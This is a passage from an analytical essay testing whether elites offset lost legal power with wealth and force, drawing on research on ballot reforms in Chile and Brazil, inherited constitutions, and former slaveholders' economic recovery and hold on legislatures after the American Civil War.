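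Land prices provide separate evidence, because buyers had apparently been paying for control of votes as well as for land. In a further paper, Baland and Robinson estimate that political control made up 25 percent of the value of Chilean land before 1958. The abstract of their follow-up article, which Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, reports that the new ballot lowered land prices by about 26 percent in areas where landlords had dominated their workers in this way.

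### Voting machines in Brazil

In the 1990s Brazil had universal suffrage, but 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. The paper ballot for state legislator required voters to write a candidate's name or five-digit number. In 1998 voters in the state of São Paulo chose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Where people voted on paper, a quarter or more of the votes in state legislative races were blank or invalid.

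Electronic machines made voting much easier. Voters typed a candidate's number on a keypad like a telephone's, and the screen showed the candidate's photograph or a warning that the number was wrong. In 1998 there were too few machines for the whole country, so the electoral authority sent them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compares municipalities just above this cutoff with those just below it, which should otherwise be alike.

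The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, from 78 to 90 percent, while turnout did not change. Municipalities on either side of the cutoff did not differ in 1994, when all of them used paper, or in 2002, when all of them used machines. The gain was about 15 points where illiteracy was above the median and 9 points where it was below. Fujiwara therefore describes the change as a de facto enfranchisement of less educated citizens.

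He then tested whether policy changed in the states, whose governments the new votes helped to elect. States where most voters lived in large municipalities got most of their machines in 1998, and the others caught up in 2002. Health spending rose faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second after 2002. An unrelated cause would have had to shift from the first group to the second at the same time as the machines did.

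Fujiwara estimates that the machines gave an effective vote to about a tenth of the electorate and raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, increasing health spending by about a third over eight years. This helped mainly poorer people, because richer Brazilians tend to use private doctors. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of underweight births among less educated mothers fell by half a percentage point. More educated mothers saw no such gains. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on valid votes because it compares only 27 states.

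The machines also helped candidates who were already strong. *Winners and Losers of the Ballot* reports that viable candidates gained vote share and the others lost it. Voters had to know a candidate's number, and the study attributes the change to the fact that viable candidates were better at getting such information to them. An elite with money for leaflets could presumably benefit from this.

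### What the three reforms have in common

None of these reforms gave a new group the right to vote. Each made an existing right easier to use.

| Reform | What stood in the voter's way | Who removed it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US South, 1965 | A registrar who could fail any applicant | Federal government | 12.4 percent more state aid for the average county in the seven states |
| Chile, 1958 | A landlord who could see the vote | National government | Right-wing vote fell 14 points more where inquilinos were common |
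| Brazil, 1998–2002 | A ballot that required writing | Federal electoral authority | Health share of state budgets rose 3.4 points |

Secrecy was decisive only in Chile. The South and Brazil already had secret ballots, but voters there had trouble registering or filling in the ballot. Outside enforcement mattered most in the South, where local officials would have kept excluding Black voters if federal officials had let them. Chile needed less supervision after the reform because landlords could no longer see how people voted and punish them for it.

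Ease of using the right is the only feature that all three cases fully share. In each case, an authority above the local level also took control of the procedure. To learn whether easy voting would have been enough without that control, researchers would need to compare these three successes with similar reforms that failed.

### Whether the reforms added votes or weakened elites

Defenders of the offset view can reply that these reforms both added votes and took away a tool of de facto power. The reforms therefore raised η, the citizens' legal advantage, and lowered φ, the power that money buys. The offset model predicts that such combined reforms will work.

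This is right for Chile. The inquilinos already had votes, and the new ballot stopped landlords from turning jobs into political control. But the new ballot was itself a change in election law, so legal rules can determine how much power wealth brings. The fall in land prices does not show how much influence landlords lost, since land would also lose value if its owners had to spend more to keep the same influence. The election results are better evidence, because the right had not won back its rural votes by 1965. Landlords did keep other means of control. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still dismiss workers for joining a union or a demonstration, since these are visible even when votes are secret.

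The reply is only partly right about the South. The literacy test was a law, so abolishing it restored legal power to Black citizens. Federal examiners and preclearance then made it harder for officials to invent a substitute, which lowered φ. Preclearance alone probably does not explain the difference that Cascio and Washington found, because two of their four comparison states, Florida and Texas, were also subject to it. Cotton-picking machines had also given planters less reason to resist.

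Brazil is the hardest case for the reply. In Fujiwara's account, the government wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, and the voting machine's chief designer called the drop in invalid votes "a surprise". The reform took no money or weapons from the rich. If they could have bought back their lost influence at the old price, as invariance requires, health spending should not have risen. The rise doesn't rule out a partial offset. To explain Brazil as a fall in φ, a defender would need evidence that money bought less influence after 1998, because without such evidence any reform that worked would count as support for the theory.

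A better defence is that elites had little reason to fight these changes. The offset model concerns rules that are worth a great deal to landowners, such as those that keep wages low, whereas a clinic or a better school costs each of them little. Cascio and Washington note that a politician can give roads and schools to several groups at once, but must take one side when voting on a law. A governor could therefore use school money to seek Black voters' support without threatening anything the planters valued more. None of the three studies measures whether wages or labour law changed.

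## The view that elites survive through the rules or through their successors

The offset theory and the commitment theory both begin with a reform that takes legal power away from the old elite. Some reforms take away less than they seem to, because the departing rulers write the new constitution themselves. In other cases the old elite loses power, but its successors govern in much the same way. Some families lose their offices and property, yet their grandchildren end up better off than their neighbours. Nobody in these cases has to win back lost power, so the explanation for persistence in each differs from the offset theory's.

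### Constitutions written by departing rulers

In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the political scientists Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions from dictatorship to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 percent, the new democracy started under a constitution that dated from a period of dictatorship. Albertus and Menaldo call these democracies "elite-biased", and call a democracy "popular" if it wrote its own constitution or went back to an earlier democratic one. Of the 80 elite-biased democracies, 26 later annulled the constitution they inherited.

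In this view, a dictator can seize the property of the rich, and no court will stop him. Rich families and senior officials may therefore prefer democracy if they can set its terms before they leave. In the commitment theory, by contrast, elites share power because they fear a revolution.

The terms may include unelected seats in the legislature, a ban on left-wing parties, immunity from prosecution and a rule that only a large majority can change these terms. The best electoral system for an old elite depends on how many votes it expects to win. In Tunisia after 2011, holdovers from the dictatorship chose proportional representation, which helps small parties, because many of the small parties were remnants of the old ruling party.

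Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a new government usually follows such rules even though it could ignore them. It may lack the votes to repeal them, and if it breaks one part of the constitution, people will doubt that it respects the rest. An open breach also gives the army and its allies a clear signal to act together, so the threat of a coup helps protect the constitution.

The estimates of the effect on policy use data that track countries over time, starting in 1950 for the size of government and in the 1970s for the other measures.

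| Share of GDP | Average, all countries | Elite-biased compared with popular democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Government consumption | 18.5 percent | 1.78 points lower |
| Spending on education, health and housing | 6.0 percent | 0.51 points lower |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | 6.7 percent | 0.58 points lower |

Each gap is a little under a tenth of the average. Former dictators benefited in a more personal way. They were about 25 percent less likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed within a year if the democracy that followed them had an inherited constitution.

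The gaps between the two kinds of democracy remain when Albertus and Menaldo control for the kind of dictatorship that came before. Their comparison of democracies with dictatorships is much less stable. In the basic estimate, government consumption is 0.9 points lower in elite-biased democracies than in dictatorships, but with the added controls it is 3.4 points higher.

The classification is also based on when a constitution was written, which is a poor guide to whom the constitution favours. Mexico's transition in 2000 counts as elite-biased because its constitution dates from 1917. But that constitution came out of a revolution, gave workers the right to strike and authorised the break-up of large estates.

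A more serious problem is that only a strong elite can impose a constitution as it leaves, and a strong elite might have kept taxes low under any constitution. In an earlier article, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy brought more redistribution only where elites were politically weak during the transition. The book controls for the old regime's type and its political parties, but not for its supporters' land or money. Some of the effect that Albertus and Menaldo attribute to constitutions may therefore come from the elite's wealth.

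### Chile's 1980 constitution

Their main example is the constitution that General Pinochet had drawn up for Chile. Voters approved it in a plebiscite that the military ran under a state of emergency. The constitution scheduled another vote for 1988 on whether Pinochet should stay in office, and 55 percent voted against him. The regime then had until the elections of December 1989 to adjust the rules, and it now knew how Chileans were likely to vote.

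It expected the right to win between a third and a half of the vote in most districts. It gave every district two seats and let the leading list take both only if it won more than twice as many votes as the next list. In a race between two lists, 34 percent of the vote therefore won as many seats as 66 percent.

The Senate had 38 elected members, two from each of 19 constituencies, and nine appointed members. Constitutional amendments needed at least three fifths of each chamber, which in the Senate meant 29 of 47 votes. If all nine appointed senators voted no, reformers needed 29 of the 38 elected seats. In two-list races, they had to beat the right by more than two to one in ten of the 19 constituencies to win that many. The right kept its Senate majority until 1998, although the centre-left held the presidency.

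Some of the protected rules concerned the labour market directly, such as the constitution's ban on collective bargaining above the level of the single firm. Employers in Chile could rely on this ban because their opponents lacked the votes to remove it, whereas employers in the offset model must keep spending to hold wages down.

The constitution did not determine every outcome. In 2014, before the electoral system changed, a centre-left government passed a tax reform meant to raise revenue by 3 percent of GDP. Albertus and Menaldo attribute the rise in income inequality during the first decade of democracy largely to the constitution, but they also report that opening trade and finance hurt unskilled workers.

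Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005, and two explanations fit the timing. One is that Pinochet had lost much of his influence after his arrest in London in 1998, which weakened the threat behind the constitution. This would suggest that the rules had depended on de facto power all along. The other is that the right had a reason to give up the appointed seats, because centre-left presidents had begun to fill them and they were starting to help the side they were meant to restrain. This supports the view that the rules themselves mattered.

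Congress replaced the two-seat system in 2015, but voters have since rejected two proposed constitutions. In 2022, 61.89 percent voted against a draft from a left-dominated convention, on a turnout of 85.86 percent, according to *How Do Constitution-Making Processes Fail?*. In 2023, voters rejected another draft from a right-dominated council. Undurraga Valdés (2026), in *From Upheaval to Uncertainty*, notes that the much-amended 1980 constitution was still in force in March 2026, although Congress had lowered the majority needed to amend it to four sevenths. By then, it survived more because voters disliked the alternatives than because of the barriers Pinochet's designers had built.

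### Mayors who outlasted Soeharto

Indonesia offers a better way to separate formal office from the strength of the people who hold it. When President Soeharto's regime fell in 1998, the mayors who had served under it were allowed to finish their five-year terms, as Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2016) explain in *An Empirical Investigation of the Legacies of Non-Democratic Regimes*. Because the terms had started in different years, some districts got a new mayor early in the transition and others had to wait. How long they waited did not depend on how powerful the mayor was.

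*The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture* (Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann, 2017) finds that districts that kept mayors from the old regime longer had worse governance and less political competition in the medium run, and that the old regime's elite kept a stronger hold there. It concludes that a slow transition gives such elites time to capture democracy.

This result counts against full offset, because a few extra years in office should make no lasting difference if elites can always make up for lost legal power. It fits partial offset well. The economists explain it in the supplement to their article with an adapted version of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model. In this account, a temporary legal advantage gave the mayors time to build up de facto power. If so, a reformer has reason to replace officials quickly, even if their successors will face the same local elite.

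### New rulers who govern like the old ones

Michels set out his "iron law of oligarchy" in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied mainly Europe's socialist parties, because they were committed to equality and so should have been the least likely to produce a ruling few.

1. Thousands of members cannot meet to decide every question, so a party hands its daily business to officials.
2. The officials do this work full time. They learn the procedures, manage the money and control the party newspaper.
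3. Most members have little time or wish to supervise them, and many are grateful to be led.
4. The officials come to depend on their posts for income and status. They grow cautious, because a bold campaign might destroy the organisation that employs them.
5. Members who want to remove them must organise too. If they succeed, their own leaders take over the same posts and acquire the same interests.

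Mosca had argued that an organised minority will defeat a disorganised majority. Michels's conclusion is bleaker, because he held that a majority creates its own ruling minority when it organises. But the steps in his argument are tendencies, so "iron law" is too strong a name. Members can limit terms of office, publish the accounts or leave for a rival party, and any of these makes leaders easier to remove.

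Acemoglu and Robinson apply the idea to whole countries and base it on incentives. In their version, political institutions make whoever holds power hard to remove. When newcomers replace the old elite, sometimes with a popular mandate, the same institutions protect the newcomers, who then have no reason to dismantle them.

Suppose a colonial government makes farmers sell their crop to a state board at 60 percent of the world price. A liberation party promises to end this and wins power. It can abolish the board, or keep it and spend the other 40 percent on its own officials and supporters. The party may keep the board even if every colonial official has gone home.

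Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe, but their 2006 article only names these countries without measuring how similar the policies were. A proper test would also have to count the countries where new rulers did change policies. A rival explanation is that a poor country may have few things it can easily tax, so even a government with no wish to enrich itself might keep an unpopular crop board.

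In South Africa, protective rules and new rulers may both have helped the old economic elite survive. Albertus and Menaldo write that the transition agreement of the 1990s entitled the outgoing National Party to a share in government for the first five years of democracy, protected white officials from dismissal and gave whites a veto over some local policies. They also argue that a new Black elite later became more concerned with guarding its own wealth than with sharing it. The agreement helps explain why the old economic elite survived, but it does not explain the new elite's conduct.

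### Families that recover after confiscation

Mosca thought that powerful families last because their children learn the right skills and meet the right people. This is hard to test because such families usually pass on money as well. China's revolutions come close to separating skills and contacts from inherited money. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence through Revolutions*, write that the Communist Revolution in the 1950s and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 aimed to end inequality in wealth and education and to stop parents from passing on advantages.

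They combined newly digitised archives with recent household surveys and census data. The revolutions made the population more equal in the short run, but the old pattern of inequality came back. In a later version, *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), they report that people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite earn 16 percent more than people from other households and have completed over 11 percent more years of schooling.

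Alesina and colleagues find evidence that elite families recovered through the knowledge, skills and values they passed on, which the state could not confiscate, and through networks of relatives that survived the revolutions. The sons of American slaveholders also recovered after their families lost much of their wealth, though they lived through a far less drastic upheaval.

The Chinese result is about families, not the landlord class, which the revolution abolished. The grandchildren's higher incomes are not evidence that they have any say in government. The 16 percent gap also compares them with other people today, not with what their grandparents had, so the families could still have lost a lot.

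Knowledge and connections are sources of de facto power, so this explanation partly overlaps with the offset theory. But in the offset model, an elite spends money to control the rules, whereas a family that teaches its children to read and do well in examinations can recover under rules it had no part in choosing.

### How to tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What survives | What should follow a reform |
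|---|---|---|
| Offset | The elite's preferred policies | The elite spends more on influence or force |
| Inherited rules | The elite's legal privileges | Policy changes when a protective clause is repealed |
| Successors | The policies, under new rulers | Policies continue even if the old elite is gone |
| Family transmission | The families' social position | Descendants recover even if policies change |

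If an elite is offsetting its losses, its efforts should increase soon after it loses office, as paramilitary attacks did in Colombia after narrow left-wing victories. An elite protected by a favourable constitution has less need to do this, but it should lose power when the clause that favours it is repealed, even if it is as rich as before. An elite that could fully offset its losses would respond to the repeal by spending more, and would keep its power.

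The successor explanation and the offset theory differ most where the old elite has died out, fled or lost its property. The offset theory predicts that policies will change, because nobody from the old elite can still pay for influence. If the same policies continue and new people profit from them, the successor explanation, or iron law, fits better.

Recovery through upbringing should also be slower than recovery through political spending. A landowner can hire gunmen before the next election, but a child needs twenty years to grow up and find a good job. If families regain their position only in the second or third generation, and without holding office in between, political spending is an unlikely cause.

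Many studies of reform measure only how unequal landholding or income is. If large estates cover as much land twenty years after a reform as before it, that could result from offset, a protective constitution or a new set of owners. To tell these apart, researchers need to know who the owners are, what they spent on politics and when the laws protecting them changed.

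## Whether planters kept power after the American Civil War

The American South is the main historical example of the offset theory. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that its planters lost slavery and, for a time, their control of elections, yet the region kept an economy of large estates and cheap labour. Historians had already argued for decades about whether the planters survived the war as an elite. The dispute covers both how much former slaveholders owned and how many public offices they held, which did not follow the same pattern.

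In 1865 the Confederacy surrendered and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. President Andrew Johnson let white Southerners form their own state governments, which they filled that autumn with former Confederate generals and officials. In 1867 Congress overrode Johnson's veto, put ten Southern states under military command and refused to readmit them until they let Black men vote. Republicans, the party of emancipation, then won elections across the South, and by the historian Eric Foner's count about 2,000 Black men held public office. The Democrats, the South's conservative party, won back one state after another in the 1870s, often helped by violence against Black voters. In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the army's guard from the Louisiana and South Carolina statehouses, and the last Republican state governments fell.

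### Who kept the land

Emancipation freed about four million people, and very few of them owned land. For a short time it seemed many might get some. The Union army's Special Field Order No. 15 confiscated a strip of coast in South Carolina, Georgia and Florida, and the promise of "40 acres and a mule" dates from these years. Johnson at first talked of confiscating the large estates. But the coastal confiscation was temporary, and by 1866 the chance of wider land reform had passed.

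Planters had therefore lost their workers but kept their land. The working paper *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) describes how planters and freed people then bargained over labour. Planters wanted to keep supervised gangs, while freed people wanted their own farms and refused to sign contracts for gang work. They settled on sharecropping, in which a family works a plot and gives the landowner part of the crop. In the five main cotton states, farms of 500 acres or more covered a third of the land in 1860 and only 11 percent in 1870. Many planters kept the title to their land and let it in plots to tenants, so this drop doesn't mean that they had sold it.

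Planters also obtained laws that punished vagrancy and barred employers from hiring away one another's workers. These laws restricted workers far less than slavery had. Black workers moved in search of better terms, and landowners had to offer them more than slaves had received. If planters were offsetting their losses, they did so only partly.

### New men or old families

Before the war, slaves made up about half of all wealth in the South, although only 21 percent of white households owned any. Between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white households fell by 38 percent at the median and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile. Keeping land gave only partial protection, because land prices fell by 60 percent in the Deep South.

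In *Origins of the New South* (1951), the historian C. Vann Woodward argued that no ruling class in American history had lost its economic foundations as completely as the planters, and that new men replaced them. He cited a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists, which concluded that about 80 percent came from families without slaves. But 79 percent of white households had owned no slaves, so the sons of slaveholders were about as common among industrialists as slaveholders had been among white households. This evidence suggests that slaveholders' sons had lost their advantage but were not excluded from industry.

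Jonathan Wiener challenged Woodward in the 1970s with a study of more than 200 of the largest landholders in five Alabama counties. Of the largest landholders in 1860, 43 percent were still in that group in 1870, compared with 47 percent over the previous, peacetime decade, so the war seemed to have made little difference. But Wiener selected people by their land, which was the asset they had kept. He also couldn't follow anyone who left the five counties, who may have been the people who had done worst or best.

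Searchable census records later solved the second problem. Dupont and Rosenbloom (2018), in *The economic origins of the postwar southern elite*, identified the 5 percent of household heads with the most total property in each region in 1870 and looked them up in the 1860 census. In the North, 40 percent of them had already been in the top 5 percent in 1860, compared with fewer than 28 percent in the South.

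Both sides can draw on this result. Southern fortunes changed hands more than Northern ones, as Woodward thought. But if the war had reshuffled wealth at random, only 5 percent of the richest Southerners after the war would have been among the richest before it. The comparison also doesn't prove that the war caused the extra turnover. In an earlier draft, *The Impact of the Civil War on Southern Wealth Holders*, Dupont and Rosenbloom (2016) noted that they would need data on the 1850s to know whether the South had already differed from the North before the war. Wiener had compared decades but not regions.

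*Wealth mobility in the United States*, a later article by Dupont and Rosenbloom (2022), suggests that the upheaval was confined to the top. They followed a random sample of 1,679 household heads from 1860 to 1870. Across the whole population, people moved up and down the wealth rankings about as much in the South as in the North. But rich Southerners lost their places more often than rich Northerners, mostly because of changes in personal property, a category that had included slaves.

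### How slaveholders' sons recovered

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) examines whether a planter's fall in 1870 was permanent or lasted only one generation. It compares white Southern families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Emancipation therefore took much more wealth from some of these families than from others.

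The census listed slaveholders separately, and many can't be matched to their households, so the economists also used surnames. In a given county, some surnames belonged mostly to slaveholders. Near the top of the wealth distribution, households with these surnames had about 15 percent less wealth in 1870 than other households that had been equally rich before the war. But households with these surnames were only about 40 percentage points more likely to have owned slaves, so the economists calculate that actual slaveholders lost about 38 percent relative to equally rich families without slaves.

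The sons of families with slaveholding surnames had "almost entirely recovered" by 1900, and the grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. If parents had passed on only money, the sons should have been 5 to 8 percent poorer than their counterparts in 1900.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the economists estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. This measure can't distinguish a farmer with a thousand acres from one with fifty in the same county, but it did show the fathers' losses in 1870, so it can detect changes this large. Second, the sons recovered relative to other Southerners, but compared with Northern families that had been equally rich in 1860, Southern families passed on about a quarter of their wartime losses to their sons.

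Ager and colleagues think social connections explain the recovery better than inherited talent or skill at managing labour. Sons recovered in towns as well as on plantations, and in counties that grew little cotton. They also tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less than their own. The evidence on marriage is indirect, because the census doesn't name a wife's father, so the economists inferred her father's background from her first name, age and state of birth.

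Local histories describe how such connections worked. One study found that more than 60 percent of textile mill owners in North Carolina came from prominent planter or farming families, which fits poorly with Woodward's account of the industrialists. Edward Copelan's family in Greene County, Georgia, had lost its slaves and much of its wealth. He left farming to become a clerk and later succeeded in trade.

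Land reform would presumably have hurt these families more. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) look at the coast that the army confiscated and at the counties where General Sherman's troops destroyed farms and property in 1864 and 1865. Rich households there lost up to 40 percent more than similar households in neighbouring counties, but their sons caught up completely. This shows that families could recover from temporarily losing land as well as losing their slaves. It is weak evidence about permanent redistribution, because the owners still had their fields after the troops left.

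### Slaveholding families in the Texas legislature

Rich sons don't necessarily hold power, so it also matters who governed. *The Long Shadow of Slavery* (Bellani, Hager and Maurer, 2022) links more than 1,200 Texas legislators who served between 1860 and 1900 to their own or their ancestors' entries in the 1860 census.

During the war, nearly all Texas legislators came from slaveholding families. Their share dropped sharply in the legislature elected in 1869, when federal authorities protected Black voters, but stayed above 30 percent. By 1873 it was back to about 60 percent. It then fell by only 0.3 percentage points a year, and in 1900 about half of all legislators still came from slaveholding families. By comparison, only about 21 percent of adult white men in Texas owned slaves in 1860.

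By 1900 these legislators were mostly the sons and grandsons of slaveholders, so the figures show whether families kept their position. The figures also include more than planters, a word historians often reserve for people who owned at least twenty slaves. Fewer than one in five of the legislators' slaveholding ancestors had owned that many. Fewer than 3 percent of Texas families had owned at least twenty slaves in 1860, yet 11.5 percent of legislators in 1900 came from such families, almost the same share as in 1861.

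On the main Reconstruction measures, such as public schools and voter registration, legislators from slaveholding families were 26 percentage points less likely than other legislators to vote with the Republicans. Party and race account for most of that gap. Among members alike in both, it shrinks to less than 2 points, which could be chance, but it is still 11 points for members whose families had owned ten or more slaves. Members from planter families were also 37 points more likely to support a poll tax in 1899.

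The laws of the 1870s favored landowners. The legislature of 1873 barred illiterate people from juries, which helped landlords in lawsuits against their tenants. The next legislature passed a Landlord and Tenant Act that greatly increased landlords' rights over tenants and their crops. Formal office gave landowners a legal claim on the harvest that they would otherwise have had to enforce by private pressure. In the same years, the Democrats nearly abolished the state school system through new laws and a constitutional convention.

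### Six states compared

Evidence from Texas alone can't show whether slaveholders did unusually well after the war, because rich men are common in most legislatures. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2026), in *The Civil War Reduced Slave Owners' Economic Power but Increased Their Political Influence*, therefore added a Northern comparison. They collected 13,993 records from 1850 to 1880, each for one man in one legislature. The records came from four states that had allowed slavery (Alabama, Florida, Kentucky and Virginia) and two that had not (New York and Wisconsin). For 7,054 records, they could find both the man's family background and the number of committees he sat on.

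They measure influence by committee seats, since committees decided which bills came forward and in what form. They define the elite as legislators from slaveholding families in the South, and as legislators from the top quarter of landowners by the value of their land in the North. They then use a difference-in-differences design, measuring how many more committee seats elite members held than other members in each region, and how this gap changed during and after the war.

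| Committee seats, elite members compared with others | Former slave states | New York and Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the war | −0.19 | −0.61 |
| Change in the gap during the war | +1.90 | +0.37 |
| Change in the gap after abolition | +1.22 | +0.67 |

After abolition, members from slaveholding families gained about 1.2 seats relative to their colleagues, in legislatures where the average member had 5.5. Bellani and colleagues conclude that the slaveholders responded to their losses by increasing their control over formal institutions, and that nothing comparable happened in the North.

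The paper's figures support this less firmly than it suggests. The Northern gain of 0.67 is smaller but also statistically significant, and the paper does not test whether the two gains differ. The gap between them is 0.55 seats, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.54 for that gap, so chance could easily have produced it. However, rich Northern members started behind their colleagues and only drew level, while the former slaveholders moved about one seat ahead, which favours the paper's interpretation.

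The timing is a bigger problem. Slaveholders made their largest gains between 1861 and 1865, and for much of that time most of them still owned their slaves, so they can't have been making up for a loss that hadn't happened yet. The war itself may explain the gains, for instance if Confederate legislatures turned to the men with the most at stake.

Counting committees is also a rough way to measure influence. A committee that controlled taxes counts the same as one appointed to tell the governor that the legislature was ready to meet. A few men held a very large number of seats, up to 79, which can shift an average considerably. In the Kentucky House, where members sat on far more committees than elsewhere, the researchers could match only 53 percent of the records, mainly because several legislators had similar names. The Texas study offers a partial check because it includes data on who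 chaired committees. Over the whole period, members from slaveholding families were 6 percentage points more likely to chair one.

The finding about seats in the legislature needs fewer assumptions. In a summary of the paper, Bellani, Hager and Maurer report that elite members typically held between 60 and 80 percent of seats in both regions. In the South their share dipped in the late 1860s, recovered in the early 1870s and then followed much the same path as in the North. The dip may have been deeper than it appears, because the 1860 census did not list slaves by name and legislators who had been enslaved are therefore hard to trace. The Texas study counted these men as coming from families that owned no slaves, but the six-state paper describes no such step.

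### What the slaveholders' return means for the offset theory

Slaveholders lost much of their wealth but, apart from a few years, kept public office. They used it to pass laws that favoured landowners, which helped them rebuild their economic power. This is the reverse of the offset theory, in which wealth makes up for lost office.

Ager and colleagues nevertheless present the recovery as an example of the offset theory, because they count abolition as a loss of de jure power. But Southern law treated slaves as property, so by Acemoglu and Robinson's definitions their owners lost a source of de facto power in 1865. They lost de jure power two years later, when Congress made the Southern states let Black men vote.

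The offset theory can explain some of this evidence. Slaveholding families lost seats once Black men could vote under federal protection, and regained them as that protection weakened. If violence and threats brought them back, their hold on formal office depended on de facto power. But violence and threats can't be the whole explanation in Texas, where most voters were white. The Democrats campaigned there against higher taxes and won the legislature in 1872, while the state police force that the Republicans had created was still in place.

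The other qualification is that the fall in planters' wealth overstates the fall in their de facto power. A planter without slaves had less money to spend on politics, but he could still decide who had a home and a job on his estate. Bellani and colleagues found that Texas counties elected more men from slaveholding families where the same people had remained the largest landowners between 1860 and 1870. They found no such link where the same people had remained the wealthiest overall. This is only a correlation across counties, and voters may have preferred established landowners for other reasons.

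The South fits a loose version of the theory better than the strict one. Planters had several sources of power, including land, family connections, experience of government and armed force, and they used those that remained to recover what they had lost. This is a weaker claim than invariance, because abolition did change economic life. Freed people could leave a bad employer and bargain over how they worked, which slaves could not do.

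### Planter wealth and later development

If planters used their power to keep labour cheap, the places where they were strongest should have stayed poorer. Ager (2013), in *The persistence of de facto power*, tests this with a new dataset on the personal wealth of the richest planters before the Civil War. He finds that counties with a relatively wealthy planter elite did significantly worse in the decades after the war and were still behind after the Second World War.

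Ager attributes this mainly to schooling. A planter who wanted unskilled field hands had little reason to pay taxes for schools, and educated workers were more likely to leave. He also finds that land prices and the output of plantation crops held up better during Reconstruction where the planters had been richer, as one would expect if they had protected the plantation economy. Members of the pre-war elite were well placed to do so, since they made up most of the delegates at the conventions that rewrote Alabama's constitution in 1865 and 1875 and Mississippi's in 1865 and 1890.

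Counties with very rich planters also tended to have the best cotton land and the most slaves, and either could have slowed later development regardless of the elite's influence. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2025) compares counties by the number of federal troops within reach and the presence of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped former slaves. Where the federal presence was stronger, Black families were more likely to own farms and homes and less likely to be sharecroppers, and these differences lasted into the early twentieth century. The gains were weaker in counties dominated by cotton.

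Frieden and colleagues suspect that entrenched planters were the reason. They acknowledge that the army did not place troops at random but sent larger garrisons to counties with larger Black populations. Even so, the contrast between cotton counties and others suggests that planters could reduce the effect of federal power but not eliminate it.

### What ended cheap-labour cotton farming

Sharecropping on large estates lasted well into the twentieth century. The laws against moving do not seem to be the main reason workers stayed so long. The historian William Cohen, whom Ager and colleagues quote, concluded that up to the First World War Black workers in most of the South could move with little interference when jobs were available. But they had nowhere better to go until factory jobs opened up in the North during the war. Over the following decades, millions of Black Southerners left.

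Migration and cotton-picking machines together undermined the planters' labour system, but it is hard to tell which caused the other. Workers may have left because machines reduced the need for their labour, but landowners may also have bought machines to replace workers who had already gone.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 helps to separate the loss of workers from mechanisation, because it drove workers away for a reason unrelated to machinery. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. Black residents left the flooded counties at once, and their numbers did not recover. Over time, landowners there modernised their farms and came to rely more on machinery and other capital than landowners in the dry counties did.

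Landowners had tried to stop people from leaving, which suggests that they preferred the old system as long as they had the workers for it. The flood removed the cheap labour that had made that system worth defending, but it did not take their land or change anyone's right to vote.

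## Whether law or violence ended Black voting in the South

By the time of the Mississippi flood, most Black Southerners had been unable to vote for a generation. The Fifteenth Amendment had protected Black men's right to vote since 1870, but by 1908 all eleven former Confederate states had got round it with poll taxes, literacy tests or other laws that did not mention race. By then, White Democrats had used violence and fraud against Black voters for decades, so scholars dispute how much the laws further reduced Black voting.

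In *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), the political scientist V. O. Key argued that the laws restricting Black voting added little and recorded a "fait accompli", because violence, threats and fraud had already driven Black men from the polls. The historian J. Morgan Kousser disagreed in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974), arguing that force had not fully excluded Black voters and that Black voting could have recovered until the laws passed. If Key was right, an elite with enough money and force hardly needs favourable rules. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the South is close to Key's.

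### Black voting before the laws

Mississippi offers the strongest support for Key's argument. In 1875 Democratic clubs there announced that no Black man who voted Republican could expect a job, and armed men stopped Black voters on their way to register. *De Jure and de Facto Determinants of Power* (Bertocchi and Dimico 2012) reports that turnout in presidential elections fell from 76 percent in 1876 to 46 percent in 1888. The state did not adopt its poll tax and literacy test until 1890.

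Kousser restated his case in *Protecting the right to vote* (Los Angeles Times, 2012). In two thirds of the counties with the worst violence of Reconstruction, large proportions of Black men still voted in the next election. Black candidates kept winning local, state and congressional offices through the 1890s. Democrats still faced real competition, since independents and Republicans won between a third and half of the vote for governor in the 1880s.

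Kousser also compared Georgia, which had a strict poll tax from 1877, with Florida, which had none until 1889. *Constitutionalizing Our Democratic Expectations* (Tolson 2021) reproduces his estimates.

| Estimated turnout, presidential elections | Black, Georgia | Black, Florida | White, Georgia | White, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 39 percent | 88 percent | 56 percent | 80 percent |
| 1884 | 38 percent | 86 percent | 40 percent | 74 percent |
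| 1888 | 19 percent | 64 percent | 56 percent | 84 percent |

The gap is very large, but the figures don't show whether Georgia already had lower turnout before its tax. Black turnout in Florida also fell by 22 points between 1884 and 1888, before that state had a poll tax, which supports Key's argument.

States did not report votes by race, so historians infer Black and white turnout by comparing counties. Suppose turnout is 60 percent where a fifth of the men are Black and 30 percent where four fifths are. A straight line through those two points implies that 70 percent of white men and 20 percent of Black men voted. The method goes wrong if white men in mostly Black counties vote at a different rate from white men elsewhere.

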